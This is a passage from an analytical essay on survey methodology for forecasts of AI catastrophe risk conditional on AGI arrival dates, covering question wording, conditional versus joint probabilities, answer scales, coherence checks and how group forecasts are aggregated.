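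Some evidence suggests that the groups mostly agree about the danger and disagree about when it will come. The Forecasting Research Institute says that the worried group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. One sceptic said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

But both the deadline and the outcome change between the first row and the last, so comparing those rows doesn't show how much each contributed. The outcome matters by itself, because the middle row has the same 2100 deadline as the first, yet the sceptics' figure is eight times as high. Between those two rows, the ratio between the groups falls from 167 to 32, while the gap grows from 20 to 31 percentage points.

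If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would contain 2.3%, 19 times their figure for existential catastrophe by 2100. Extending the period to the full thousand years would multiply that by another 13. In this case the wider set of harms would account for more of the increase than the longer period. If the sceptics put very little of the 30% before 2100, as their median date of 2450 for AI taking over suggests, the longer period would account for more. Asking them about existential catastrophe within a thousand years and about the broader harms by 2100 would have settled which accounted for more.

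The institute's recruitment method would also have narrowed the gap between the two groups on almost any other question. It chose sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and worried participants whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe by then above 10%. Groups picked because they disagree on one question will usually disagree less when the deadline, the outcome or both change.

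## How respondents read the condition and the answer scale

Respondents who agree on what counts as AGI and as a catastrophe can still understand "given AGI by 2030" differently. One supposes she has learned that AGI arrived by then and revises her other beliefs accordingly. Another keeps his other expectations about the world fixed and only moves AGI's arrival earlier. A third imagines a government or company acting to bring AGI forward and includes the side effects of that action in the risk estimate.

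These readings can lead one person to very different numbers. A hypothetical respondent thinks there is a 20% chance that today's AI methods are enough for AGI. She gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 if they are enough, and a 5% chance if it needs new ideas. Her overall probability of AGI by 2030 is therefore 16% + 4%, or 20%. She puts the risk of catastrophe from AGI arriving by 2030 at 50% if today's methods are enough and 20% if they aren't.

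| What she supposes | Chance that today's methods are enough | Risk if they are | Risk if they aren't | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns that AGI arrived by 2030 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 44% |
| AGI appears by 2030 in the world she expected | 20% | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| A crash programme brings AGI forward to 2030 | 20% | 70% | 45% | 50% |

If she learns that AGI arrived by 2030, she will conclude that today's methods were probably enough, because they account for 16 of her 20 percentage points. If she only imagines adding AGI to the world she expected, she draws no such conclusion. She would also learn nothing about the methods from a crash programme that is certain to succeed, but she thinks the haste would make AGI of both kinds more dangerous.

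Another respondent's answers could fall in the reverse order. If she thought AGI built with today's methods was safer, so that the 50% and the 20% were swapped, she would answer 26% if she learned that AGI had arrived and 44% if she imagined inserting it.

Only the answer based on learning, 44%, is a conditional probability in the mathematical sense. Multiplying it by her 20% chance of AGI gives the correct joint probability, 8.8%, whereas the 26% would give 5.2%. But a politician deciding whether to start the crash programme needs the 50%, along with her estimate of the risk without the programme. The 44% would mislead him because it partly reflects what an early arrival would reveal about AI methods, which his decision can't change.

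The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation around the difference between observing an event and bringing it about. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand tells you nothing about the weather. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, ran four studies of how people answer counterfactual questions about causes, starting from the predictions of Pearl's theory. The two psychologists' later work showed that answers can vary widely with the exact phrasing of the supposition. An organiser therefore can't count on everyone reading "given" in the same way, and could use one of these wordings instead:

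- "Suppose you learn at the end of 2030 that AGI has arrived, and you learn nothing else. Change your other beliefs in whatever way best explains the news. How likely is a catastrophe?"
- "Suppose AGI exists by the end of 2030. Ignore the question of how it came so soon, and keep your present views about AI methods and about how prepared the world will be. How likely is a catastrophe?"
- "Suppose the US government starts a crash programme next month that is certain to produce AGI by the end of 2030. How likely is a catastrophe? How likely is one if the government starts no such programme?"

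The last wording needs the word "certain" because, if the programme might fail, its success would be evidence that AGI was easy to build, and the respondent would have to revise her beliefs about methods. The wording about ignoring how AGI came so soon describes a rather odd world, and few people would want that number for its own sake. It is useful for comparison with the "you learn" wording, because the difference between the two answers shows how much a respondent infers from the date.

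### When the condition seems nearly impossible

People who consider an early arrival nearly impossible have the most trouble revising their beliefs to fit it. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) pointed out that when an expert calculates a probability, the result assumes that the argument behind it is sound. If the calculated probability is much smaller than the chance that the argument is flawed, the result is suspect. They applied this to risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva.

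The same reasoning applies to a condition. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that gives AGI by 2030 a chance of 1 in 100,000. He is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and would give AGI by 2030 a 10% chance if it isn't. His overall probability is then about 0.1%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If he learned that AGI had arrived by 2030, he should be 99% sure that the argument was unsound. So to answer the question, he has to forecast from the beliefs he would hold after giving up his own account of AI, and he has probably never worked out what those are.

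His answer will also be unstable. Another sceptic can think of two explanations for AGI by 2030. Either AI research was far easier than she thought, in which case she puts the risk of catastrophe at 60%, or experts called a fairly weak system AGI, in which case she puts it at 2%. If she gives each explanation a probability of 0.1%, her answer is 31%. On another day she might give the second explanation 0.4%. She would still call AGI by 2030 extremely unlikely, at 0.5% rather than 0.2%, but her answer would fall to 14%. If she had given each explanation 20%, the same 0.3-point increase would change her answer by only about 0.2 points.

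Nobody appears to have measured this instability by asking sceptics the same AI question twice. An organiser can at least ask each respondent how probable the condition is, as Rosenberg and colleagues did, and treat the risk estimate with caution when that probability is very low.

### Joint probabilities given by mistake

Some respondents may report the probability that AGI arrives by 2030 and a catastrophe follows, instead of supposing that AGI arrives by then. The respondent with the 44% would then say 8.8%.

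Psychologists have seen this mistake in a simple game of chance. In *Understanding Conditionals in the East*, Nakamura, Shao and colleagues (2018) repeated a French experiment with 175 Chinese and 197 Japanese students. They showed each student seven chips: three square and black, one square and white, two round and black, and one round and white. Some students judged the chance that "if the chip is square, then it is black" would be true of a randomly drawn chip, while others judged the chance of winning a bet on that statement. Three of the four square chips are black, so the conditional probability is 3/4. The joint probability, that the chip is both square and black, is 3/7.

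In the French experiment, more than 60% of participants gave the conditional probability and about 15% gave the joint one. The Chinese and Japanese students were more inclined to consider all seven chips, especially when the statement was a bet. One explanation for the joint answers is that they take less work. A participant only has to count the square black chips among the seven, whereas the conditional answer requires setting the round chips aside first. Joint answers become rarer with practice.

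Probably fewer than 15% of AI forecasters would do the same. Nakamura and colleagues note that researchers have found no joint answers for more ordinary statements, such as "If global warming continues, then Hamburg will be flooded". A question about AGI is more like the statement about Hamburg than the one about chips. But respondents may be tempted to combine the two probabilities if a survey asks for the probability of AGI immediately before the risk.

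If 15% of a group with the respondent's beliefs gave the joint probability, the group's average would fall from 44% to about 39%, and its median wouldn't change. The error would be larger among people who doubt that AGI is near. Someone who sees a 1% chance of AGI by 2030, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it arrives by then, would report a joint probability of 0.4%. An analyst might then conclude that people with long timelines think early AGI is safe, when they only think it is unlikely.

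*A New Visualization for Probabilistic Situations Containing Two Binary Events* describes participants who made the opposite mistake, giving a conditional probability when the question asked for a joint one. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report whose totals equalled their answers to the fifth premise may have done the same.

Asking for the joint probability and dividing it by the probability of AGI would be no more reliable. In *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012) had 39 people estimate the chances of real one-off events, separately and together. Their average estimates were 15% that the United States would adopt open borders, 46% that it would make English its official language, and 26% that it would do both. Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. People seemed to be roughly averaging the separate probabilities, and an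 analyst who divided 26% by 15% would get a conditional probability of 173%. As the psychologists' theory predicted, people did better if they had estimated the separate events first.

A plain instruction would probably prevent most of the confusion: "Consider only the futures in which AGI arrives by 2030. Do not lower your answer because AGI may arrive later or never." An organiser could also include the chip problem as a check.

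### Asking for a year or for a probability

No published experiment appears to have tested how different readings of "given", confusion with joint probabilities, or the answer scale affect responses to a question about AI risk given an arrival date. *Prediction Thread* varied the details of a dated condition, but it showed every version to the same readers. Organisers' knowledge of scales comes from questions about arrival alone, or about risk with no arrival date.

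The best-documented effect concerns arrival. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers about when AI would reach various milestones. They asked some for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. They asked others for its probability within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both versions ask for points on the same curve, so the researchers call them logically equivalent, but respondents treated them differently on every prediction question. For machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, naming years rather than probabilities went with a median date about 29% closer, after allowing for region, seniority and other characteristics. (The estimate was only just statistically significant.)

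The gap was larger in 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and randomly assigned each to one version throughout. The half who named years put a 50% chance of such machines 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski's 20 and 40 years are medians of the same answers before curve-fitting. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also used both versions to ask about AI with subjective experience.

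The way a survey asks about AGI arrival can change the conditional risk when an analyst weights a risk curve by the survey's arrival probabilities. For example, if the risk of catastrophe is 40% for AGI before 2040 and 10% for AGI from 2040 to 2070, and the survey gives those periods probabilities of 50% and 25%, the risk given AGI by 2070 is 30%. If a different way of asking produces probabilities of 30% and 30%, that risk falls to 25%, and the joint probability of AGI by 2070 and catastrophe falls from 22.5% to 15%.

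The same survey gave dates that were even further apart, 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know how much of this gap comes from wording. They told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" before the question about tasks, but gave no such instruction for occupations, so only the 2047 date is conditional on that assumption. Respondents also had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations.

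### Small changes to a question about extinction

Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned respondents one of three wordings of a question about extinction. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without any assumption about when advanced AI would arrive. Another question asked respondents to assume that machines able to do every task would eventually exist, and to say how good or bad their long-run effect on humanity would be.

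| Question | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| They do so within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad", for example extinction, given that the machines exist | 2,704 | 9% | 5% |

Respondents asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more likely. The difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 survey found a similar difference in the same direction. Perhaps naming a mechanism helps people imagine the outcome. Open Philanthropy and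 the Future Fund named loss of control in their risk questions, and may have received somewhat higher figures because of it.

The question in the last row produced the lowest mean, which is stranger because assuming that the machines will exist should raise the risk if it changes it at all, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction. The format may be responsible, since respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and people tend to give some probability to every category on a list. Of the four questions, this is the closest to one about risk given AGI, although it doesn't specify a date.

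### Percentages and odds

Changing the answer scale had a much larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 American college graduates alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, and later gave people from the same sample a different scale. Karger and colleagues' *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), the institute's report on the tournament, includes the original survey.

| Median answer | As a percentage | As "1 in X", with examples |
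|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The two surveys' answers differ by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction from AI. Before answering, respondents in the second survey saw ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median respondent rated extinction this century as less likely than the newborn becoming president.

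The institute changed both the form of the answer and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered. A survey could separate the two by showing one group the lightning and newborn examples as percentages and asking another group for odds after examples such as a die landing on five. Many of these respondents probably had no number in mind beforehand. They may have wanted to say "possible but very unlikely" and used the scale to work out which number meant that.

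Grace and colleagues cite this result and warn that the effect might apply to some degree to the AI researchers they surveyed, though expertise and training with numbers might reduce it. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so it is less likely that a few examples of rare events would have brought their answers down to one in millions.

AI's share of the total extinction risk is similar on both scales, at 40% when people answer in percentages and 50% when they answer in odds, even though their estimates of the risk itself differ by a factor of more than half a million. If comparisons between arrival dates are similarly stable, a survey of the public might reliably show that people think AGI in 2030 is twice as dangerous as AGI in 2050, but give almost no information about how dangerous they think either would be.

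### Predicting what a panel will say

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what percentage of the panel's members would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best match for what had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results in November 2025, described the answers as a probability, stating that the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

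The forum writer titotal explains the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A respondent might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Her expected share is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. This is her best answer because the institute scores the squared error. If it scored the absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Both figures differ from the 23% chance she gives rapid progress.

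titotal thought that many respondents had probably answered a simpler question than the one on the page. The descriptions of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages, with no reminder at the end of what the question was, and one superforecaster admitted to having misread it. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow one, household robots can already make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, which may have led people to treat fairly quick progress as the minimum.

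The institute corrected the report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panel members to say "rapid". It defended asking about the panel's votes because they can be counted, while a direct forecast of progress could not be scored if people in 2030 disagree about how rapid it has been. Ezra Karger of the institute gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens, but whose prediction of what his colleagues will say is still useful. Karger also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

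titotal accepted that last point, and that some questions should be scoreable, but replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or may think the panel will answer at random. titotal proposed asking for each expert's own probabilities first, and then for scoreable predictions about the panel.

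The extra questions would be worth asking for anyone who wants to combine the scenarios with the panel's later estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100, which were 2% given slow progress and 10% given rapid progress. If we ignore the moderate scenario, a 23% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.8%. But a respondent who expects 23% of the panel to say "rapid", and who has the beliefs about the panel in the example above, gives rapid progress only a 4.6% chance, which would lower the overall risk to 2.4%.

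### Seven bins and an added assumption

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the views of 89 audience members before and after the talk. It adapted the question about future AI advances from Grace and colleagues' survey, where the mean answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. Before the talk, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was in the 40% to 60% range.

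Much of the difference probably arises because the audience chose to attend a talk with that title. More than two years of AI progress also separate the surveys. Kestin and Soares also changed the question. The surveyed researchers could enter any number, while the audience chose among seven ranges, divided at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95%. Each range had a label, such as "unlikely" for 5% to 20% and "possible but unlikely" for 20% to 40%.

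Kestin and Soares calculated the mean from the midpoints of these ranges. The widest ranges span 20 points, so using midpoints shifts each answer by at most 10 points, which can't explain most of a 34-point gap. The choice of ranges may matter more. Five of the seven begin at 20% or higher, and the middle one is around 50%, a natural choice for someone with no idea. The labels could also conflict with people's own estimates. Someone who would have written 10%, and considers catastrophe "possible but unlikely", might choose the range with that label and be counted as 30%.

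The other change was an added instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". If a respondent thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will intervene, and puts the risk at 20% if they do and 60% if they don't, this instruction raises her answer from 40% to 60%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that it may have pushed estimates up, and list it with the ranges, the audience and the passage of time as likely reasons for the gap. No part of the audience answered the original wording, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The event itself made a smaller difference, raising the mean by about six points to 56.9%.

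Like "given AGI by 2030", the instruction to assume that governments leave AI companies alone can be read in more than one way. If governments mostly intervene when AI looks dangerous, their not intervening would suggest that AI had looked fairly safe. A respondent who imagines governments standing aside whatever happens can't infer this, and should give a higher figure.

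## Checking whether the answers fit together

People who misread a condition, or never compare their answers, can give figures that are inconsistent with each other. An analyst can catch some of these inconsistencies with arithmetic alone.

Suppose a respondent gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2043 and an 80% chance by 2070. She puts the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 30% given AGI by 2043 and at 20% given AGI by 2070. Her joint probabilities are 40% × 30%, or 12%, for the earlier cutoff and 80% × 20%, or 16%, for the later one. Every future that counts towards the 12% also counts towards the 16%, so the extra four points must come from futures in which AGI arrives between the cutoffs. She gives such an arrival a 40% chance, so the risk if it happens is 4/40, or 10%. With F(T) again standing for the probability of AGI by year T, and R(T) for the risk given AGI by then, the calculation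 is

risk between the cutoffs = (F(2070)R(2070) − F(2043)R(2043)) / (F(2070) − F(2043)).

If her risk given AGI by 2070 were 12% instead of 20%, her joint probability for the later cutoff would fall to 9.6%, below the 12% for the earlier one, and the formula would give −2.4/40, or −6%. A risk can't be negative, so at least one of her four answers has to change. If the other three stay the same, her risk given AGI by 2070 must be between 15% and 65%. At 15%, AGI arriving between the cutoffs would carry no risk, and at 65% it would always end in catastrophe.

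Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Here, the trader pays the respondent $9.60 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2070 and a catastrophe follows. He sells her a $12 ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2043 and a catastrophe follows. She considers both prices fair. The trader keeps the $2.40 difference and can't lose it, because whenever he owes her $100, she owes him $100 too.

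The recovered risk is much less precise than the answers used to calculate it. If the respondent rounded to the nearest five points, her 20% could stand for anything from 17.5% to 22.5%, and the risk between the cutoffs could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. The imprecision is greater when little probability lies between the cutoffs. Someone who gives AGI a 75% chance by 2043 and 80% by 2070, with risks of 30% and 29%, implies a 14% risk for arrivals in between. Changing the 29% to 28% would make the result −2%. An analyst shouldn't call answers incoherent over one percentage point. Paleka and colleagues also allow for some noise, and count an inconsistency as a failure only when it is at least as bad as giving the two main American parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency.

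The two risk questions must also have the same outcome deadline. If the 30% covered catastrophes up to 2200 and the 12% only those up to 2100, the respondent might expect much of the risk to fall in the 22nd century.

### What separate answers imply about the conditional

Some surveys ask how likely AGI is by some date and how likely a catastrophe is, but not how likely the catastrophe is given AGI. The two separate answers still limit what the conditional answer could be. With A for arrival by the date and C for the catastrophe,

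max(0, P(A) + P(C) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(C | A) ≤ min(1, P(C) / P(A)).

The upper limit comes from placing as many of the catastrophes as possible in futures with AGI, and the lower limit from placing as few as possible there. If AGI arrives in 50 of 100 futures and 10 of the 100 end in catastrophe, the risk given AGI could be anything from zero to 20%. If AGI arrives in 90 futures and 30 end in catastrophe, at least 20 of the catastrophes must happen in futures with AGI, because only 10 futures lack it, so the risk given AGI is between 22% and 33%. Separate answers therefore narrow the range quite well for people who are nearly sure that AGI will arrive by the date, but only a little for anyone else.

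If a survey collects the conditional answer as well, the three figures imply a fourth, the risk if AGI does not arrive by the date:

P(C | not A) = (P(C) − P(A) × P(C | A)) / (1 − P(A)).

Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of answers from their worried and sceptical participants. Each set gave a probability of existential catastrophe, a probability of some earlier event, and the risk of catastrophe if that event happened. Together these imply a fourth figure, the risk if the event does not happen, which must lie between zero and 100%. The researchers asked people with impossible answers to revise them, and dropped six sets that stayed impossible or whose respondents declined to revise them. They dropped seven more because the implied figure was exactly zero or 100%, which is logically possible but hardly believable for events of this kind.

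Losing only 2% of the sets is a good result, although the six lost were only those that still contained contradictions after a request to fix them. The test is also easy to pass. Someone who picked all three percentages at random between zero and 100 would pass half the time, because for any conditional risk they picked, the share of possible overall risks that fit is one minus their probability of the event, which averages a half. Rosenberg and colleagues made the same point using the example of a chimpanzee throwing darts.

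### Samotsvety's direct and derived figures

For Samotsvety's September 2022 forecasts, eleven members answered five questions. Their answers let an analyst compare a conditional risk that they gave directly with one calculated by division.

| Question | All 11 | Range | The 5 newcomers to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | 23% |
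| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 3–91.5% | 14% |
| TAI by 2100 | 81% | 45–99.5% | 86% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 77% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 26% |

The last column covers forecasters who weren't highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the group reported their answers separately to reduce worries about shared bias.

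Dividing the 25% for takeover by the 81% for TAI gives 31%, the risk of takeover given TAI by 2100, if takeover requires TAI. The direct answer about AGI by 2070 was 38%. The two figures differ in at least five ways:

- The 38% covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes, while the 31% covers only takeover by misaligned AI. Lifland said the difference mattered for his own forecast and guessed that it did for several others.
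- The 38% assumes arrival by 2070, while the 31% allows arrival up to 2100.
- The 38% has no deadline for the catastrophe, while the 31% stops at 2100.
- The 38% uses the Future Fund's definition of AGI. The 31% combines a question about TAI with one about takeover, which excluded futures where some other catastrophe came before APS systems.
- The group gave the 38% directly, while the 31% is a ratio of two group averages.

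The first and third differences raise the 38% figure, and so does the second if later arrival is safer. A seven-point gap therefore doesn't suggest that the answers are inconsistent. If anything, the gap is surprisingly small. Among the five newcomers, the gap is also about seven points, between a direct estimate of 23% and a derived one of 16%.

Dividing one average by another can produce a gap this large by itself. Samotsvety combined its members' answers to each question by dropping the highest and lowest, converting the rest to odds, and taking the geometric mean. In the example below, two coherent forecasters think that takeover requires TAI.

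| | TAI by 2100 | Takeover, given TAI | Takeover by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 75% | 50% | 32% |

The respondents' combined answer to the conditional question is 50%, but dividing their combined risk estimate (32%) by their combined probability of transformative AI (75%) gives 43%. Dropping the extreme answers to each question separately adds another distortion, since the person who gave the highest risk estimate may not be the one who gave the highest probability of transformative AI.

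Lifland's own figures avoid the averaging problem. He gave a 35% chance of takeover by 2100 and an 80% chance of TAI, which implies a 44% chance of takeover given TAI. In his thread that month, he put the risk of any AI existential catastrophe at 50% to 55% for AGI arriving between 2030 and 2060. These estimates fit together well, since in the thread he included more kinds of catastrophe and set no deadline.

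### A newsletter's mistake

When the newsletter *Future Matters* reported the Samotsvety forecasts, it originally said that takeover made up roughly two-thirds of the group's overall AI risk, a figure it apparently got by dividing 25% by 38%. Lifland pointed out that the 38% is conditional on AGI but the 25% is not. He divided the derived 31% by 38% instead and got about 82%. The newsletter now puts the share at roughly four fifths.

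Dividing an unconditional takeover risk by a conditional catastrophe risk gives a number that depends on both the share of catastrophes that are takeovers and the probability that TAI arrives. Suppose a group gives TAI a 40% chance of arriving, puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it does, and thinks every catastrophe would be a takeover. Its unconditional takeover risk is 20%. Dividing that by 50% would suggest that takeovers make up 40% of the catastrophe risk, when they make up all of it.

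The corrected share is still rough because it divides the risk of takeover by 2100, given TAI by 2100, by the risk of catastrophe at any time, given AGI by 2070. If early arrival is more dangerous, the group's risk of takeover given AGI by 2070 would be above 31%, and the share would be above 82%. If some takeovers happen without TAI, the 31% is too high. An organiser could have asked for the share directly.

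### A missing date and the word "barring"

Samotsvety didn't report a probability of AGI by 2070, but it must lie between the group's 32% for AGI within 20 years and its 73% for AGI by 2100. An analyst can therefore only narrow the joint probability of AGI by 2070 and an AI catastrophe to between 12% and 28%.

A straight line between the two known dates gives about a 52% chance of AGI by 2070 and a joint probability of about 20%. The group put the chance of takeover by 2100 at 25%, so at least five percentage points must come from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100. The same line gives a 21% chance of AGI arriving in that period. If it did, the risk of takeover by 2100 would have to be about 25% or more.

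That result depends heavily on the word "barring", which excluded earlier catastrophes from the takeover question but not from the AGI questions. If AGI and TAI meant the same thing to the forecasters, the drop from 81% for TAI to 73% for AGI would imply about a 10% chance that another catastrophe happens first. Lowering the 25% takeover estimate by a tenth to allow for this gives 22.5%, which reduces the minimum risk if AGI arrives late from about 25% to 13%. The forecaster who gave TAI a 99.5% chance gave AGI at most 80%, so that forecaster either saw a large risk of an earlier catastrophe or thought AGI was much harder to achieve than TAI.

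### Testing the tournament's superforecasters

The survey after the 2022 persuasion tournament (XPT) supplies all three figures needed to test the implied fourth. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 13%, under the Future Fund's definition, and that of TAI by 2070 at 3.8%. The rest of the table combines these probabilities with the risks that Hadshar reported elsewhere.

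| | Arrival by 2070 | Extinction by 2100, if so | Product | AI extinction by 2100, no condition | Implied risk without arrival by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI | 13% | 1% | 0.13% | 0.225% | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, TAI | 3.8% | 1% | 0.04% | 0.225% | 0.19% |
| AI experts, AGI | 20% | 6% | 1.2% | 2% | 1% |
| AI experts, TAI | 15% | 3% | 0.45% | 2% | 1.8% |

Every row passes the check, because no product is larger than the unconditional risk beside it. The conditional question asked about extinction from any cause, which can only have made the products larger, so the superforecasters would presumably also have passed if it had asked about AI alone.

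An analyst could easily have reported a failure by using the wrong forecast of when AGI arrives. With a 1% risk given AGI and 0.225% overall, the test fails if the chance of AGI by 2070 is above 22.5%. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, and a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, rising to about 75% by 2100. Both series would imply a chance of AGI by 2070 well above 22.5%, but neither uses the definition in the risk question. Using the 3% risk of extinction by 2200 would also produce a failure, since 13% × 3% is 0.39%. That comparison would be wrong because the 3% covers a century that the 0.225% leaves out.

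Even with the right definition and deadline, a failure could have had innocent causes:

- The unconditional forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, while the survey ran from November to February. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so some respondents may have changed their minds between the two.
- Tournament forecasters worked in teams and had incentives for accuracy. The survey offered neither.
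- The two questions counted different kinds of extinction.
- The experts' figures come from slightly different people, 21 for the unconditional risk and 23 for the others.
- All the figures are medians, and medians need not obey the rule that each person's answers obey.

### Rules that group figures can and can't break

As with the median premises in Carlsmith's chain, the medians of a perfectly coherent group can fail the test, because the middle person on one question is often not the middle person on another. Averages can fail it too, as two of Rosenberg and colleagues' worried participants show. Both considered whether world output would grow by 15% in any year before 2070, the tournament survey's definition of TAI.

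| | Chance of such growth | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if not | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Vincent" | 35% | 60% | 13.9% | 30% |
| "Stella" | 52% | 1% | 19.8% | 10% |
| Average | 43.5% | 30.5% | 16.9% | 20% |

Vincent thought an AI able to transform the economy would probably also be able to destroy humanity. Stella noticed that the question excluded output from AI that humans don't control, so growth on this scale would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. Each person's figures fit together, but combining the first three averages by the rule gives 22.8% instead of 20%. The averages also suggest that the pair see growth as fairly bad news, which neither of them believes.

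The Forecasting Research Institute drew a diagram of how AI experts' risk estimates would respond to various events. Because the experts had answered different sets of questions, it multiplied the whole group's average risk of extinction, 17%, by the average proportional change for each event. In a footnote to *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) warn that this method sometimes gives quite different results from doing the calculation for each person first.

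Some rules that hold for each person's answers also hold for the group's medians. If every person's first answer is no higher than their second, the median first answer can't be higher than the median second. So if the medians break such a rule and the same people answered both questions, at least one person must have broken it too.

The survey after the tournament, for example, asked for the probability of TAI by 2070 and, separately, whether 15% growth would occur by 2100. TAI was defined as exactly that growth, so the figure for 2100 should be at least as high as the one for 2070.

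| Median | TAI by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
| AI experts (23) | 15% | 5% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |

All three groups' answers fail this check. At least 12 of the 23 AI experts must have given 15% or more for 2070, and at least 12 must have given 5% or less for 2100. If the same 23 people answered both questions, at least one person gave both answers. Most likely, people focused on the words "transformative AI" and paid less attention to the growth figure in the definition. If so, the risks they gave "given TAI" may not describe a world with 15% growth.

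Answers about AGI in the same survey are also hard to reconcile. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI will arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072), but only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070. Among experts, the shares were 61% and 36%. The two extra years can't explain much of these gaps. Perhaps some respondents agreed that AGI "will arise" even though they thought it less likely than not, or had a looser idea of AGI in mind when they weren't giving a probability.

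### What the 2026 leaders' survey can show

The 59 AI safety leaders in the February 2026 survey put the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25% and an average of 34%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone used it to do so. People who expected AGI later tended to give lower risks (correlation −0.25).

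The correlation is weak. Differences in AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

The risk estimates have a standard deviation of 24 points. The middle half of the AGI dates span five years, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years. On those figures, someone whose AGI date is a year later gives a risk about 1.5 points lower. This is a difference between respondents, so it doesn't show that AI safety leaders think a ten-year delay would reduce the risk by 15 points.

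A correlation between expected AGI dates and risk estimates compares different people, so it doesn't show how any one person thinks the risk would change with the date. Suppose one leader expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk at 60%, another expects it in 2035 and says 30%, and a third expects it in 2040 and says 10%. The correlation is strongly negative, but all three might think the date makes no difference. They may instead disagree about how powerful AI will be, and someone who expects it to be very powerful would tend to give both an early date and a high risk. Or suppose the three expect AGI on those same dates but all put the risk at 20%, and each thinks a ten-year delay would halve it. Their answers would show no relationship between date and risk, even though each of them thinks the date matters a lot.

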